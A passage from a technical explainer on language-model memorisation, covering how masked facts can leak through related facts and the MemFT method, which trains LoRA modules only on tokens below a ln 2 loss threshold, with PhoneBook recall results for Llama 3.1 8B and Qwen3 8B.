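A model might also work out a masked value from related facts. If the loss mask covers Napoleon's birth date but the text says that he died in May 1821 at the age of 51, the model could infer that he was born in 1769 or 1770.

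The LMLM experiments are consistent with such leaks but do not measure them. The model's correct T-REx answers without a database could come from mentions that the annotator missed, from related facts or from guessing, and Zhao and colleagues note that some knowledge remains in the weights. None of the experiments above separates these causes, but one could do so by inventing facts, masking them in some sentences and varying how many unmasked sentences state them.

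### Training only on what the model has not yet memorised

A mask can also make memorising more efficient. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains a small addition to some of its matrices. A frozen matrix W normally turns an input x into W x. With LoRA, the output becomes

W x + B A x

where A shrinks x to r numbers and B expands them again. The rank r sets how many new parameters there are to store things in. Xu and colleagues trained LoRA modules to reproduce texts of different lengths and found that the loss fell by

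reduction = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

where ℓ is the number of tokens to memorise and the other letters are constants fitted to the data, with C, α and β positive. The formula explained at least 98% of the variation in each setting. It covers only runs whose final loss stayed above 0.69, so it describes texts that the model had not yet fully memorised.

The figure of 0.69 is ln 2, the loss when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. Above 0.5, no other token can be more likely, so a model that always picks the most likely token will get it right. Below 0.5, another token may be more likely, and the model will then pick that one instead. One such mistake can ruin a long answer, because the model continues from it. A low average loss doesn't rule this out. If 99 correct tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has 0.3, the average loss is only 0.013, but the model still gets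 that one token wrong if another candidate has 0.4.

Xu and colleagues' method, MemFT, therefore directs training at tokens whose probability is below the threshold. The simple version gives a token a weight of 1 if its loss is above ln 2 (a probability below one half) and 0 otherwise, so the mask changes as the model learns. A second version uses a softer threshold, concentrates on the tokens around the first mistake and introduces the training examples gradually.

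Xu and colleagues tested both on PhoneBook, a set of names and phone numbers. In the original test, the prompt contains the list and the model has to find the number there. They removed the list, so the model had to recall the number from memory. The table shows the percentage of numbers the models reproduced exactly, averaged over eight list lengths.

| Model and rank | Normal loss | MemFT, simple | MemFT, second version |
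|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rank 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rank 8 | 28.0 | 53.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rank 32 | 47.0 | 73.9 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rank 64 | 59.3 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, rank 1 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, rank 8 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, rank 32 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, rank 64 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On the phone-number lists, MemFT made a large difference for Llama and a small one for Qwen, but Llama's lists had more entries. The researchers matched the lists by token count, and Llama splits phone numbers into fewer tokens, so its lists had about 250 to 8,000 entries and Qwen's had about 100 to 3,200. Qwen gained much more from MemFT on long sequences of random tokens. At rank 128, it got 40% of the tokens right with the normal loss and 100% with the simple version of MemFT.

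The threshold suits phone numbers because each name has one correct number. Ordinary text often allows several continuations, and there the simple version would distort the probabilities. If a word comes next 90% of the time, then once its probability passes 0.5, training ignores the cases where that word comes next and scores only those where another word does. This pushes its probability back down, so by this reasoning it would stay near 0.5 instead of reaching 0.9.
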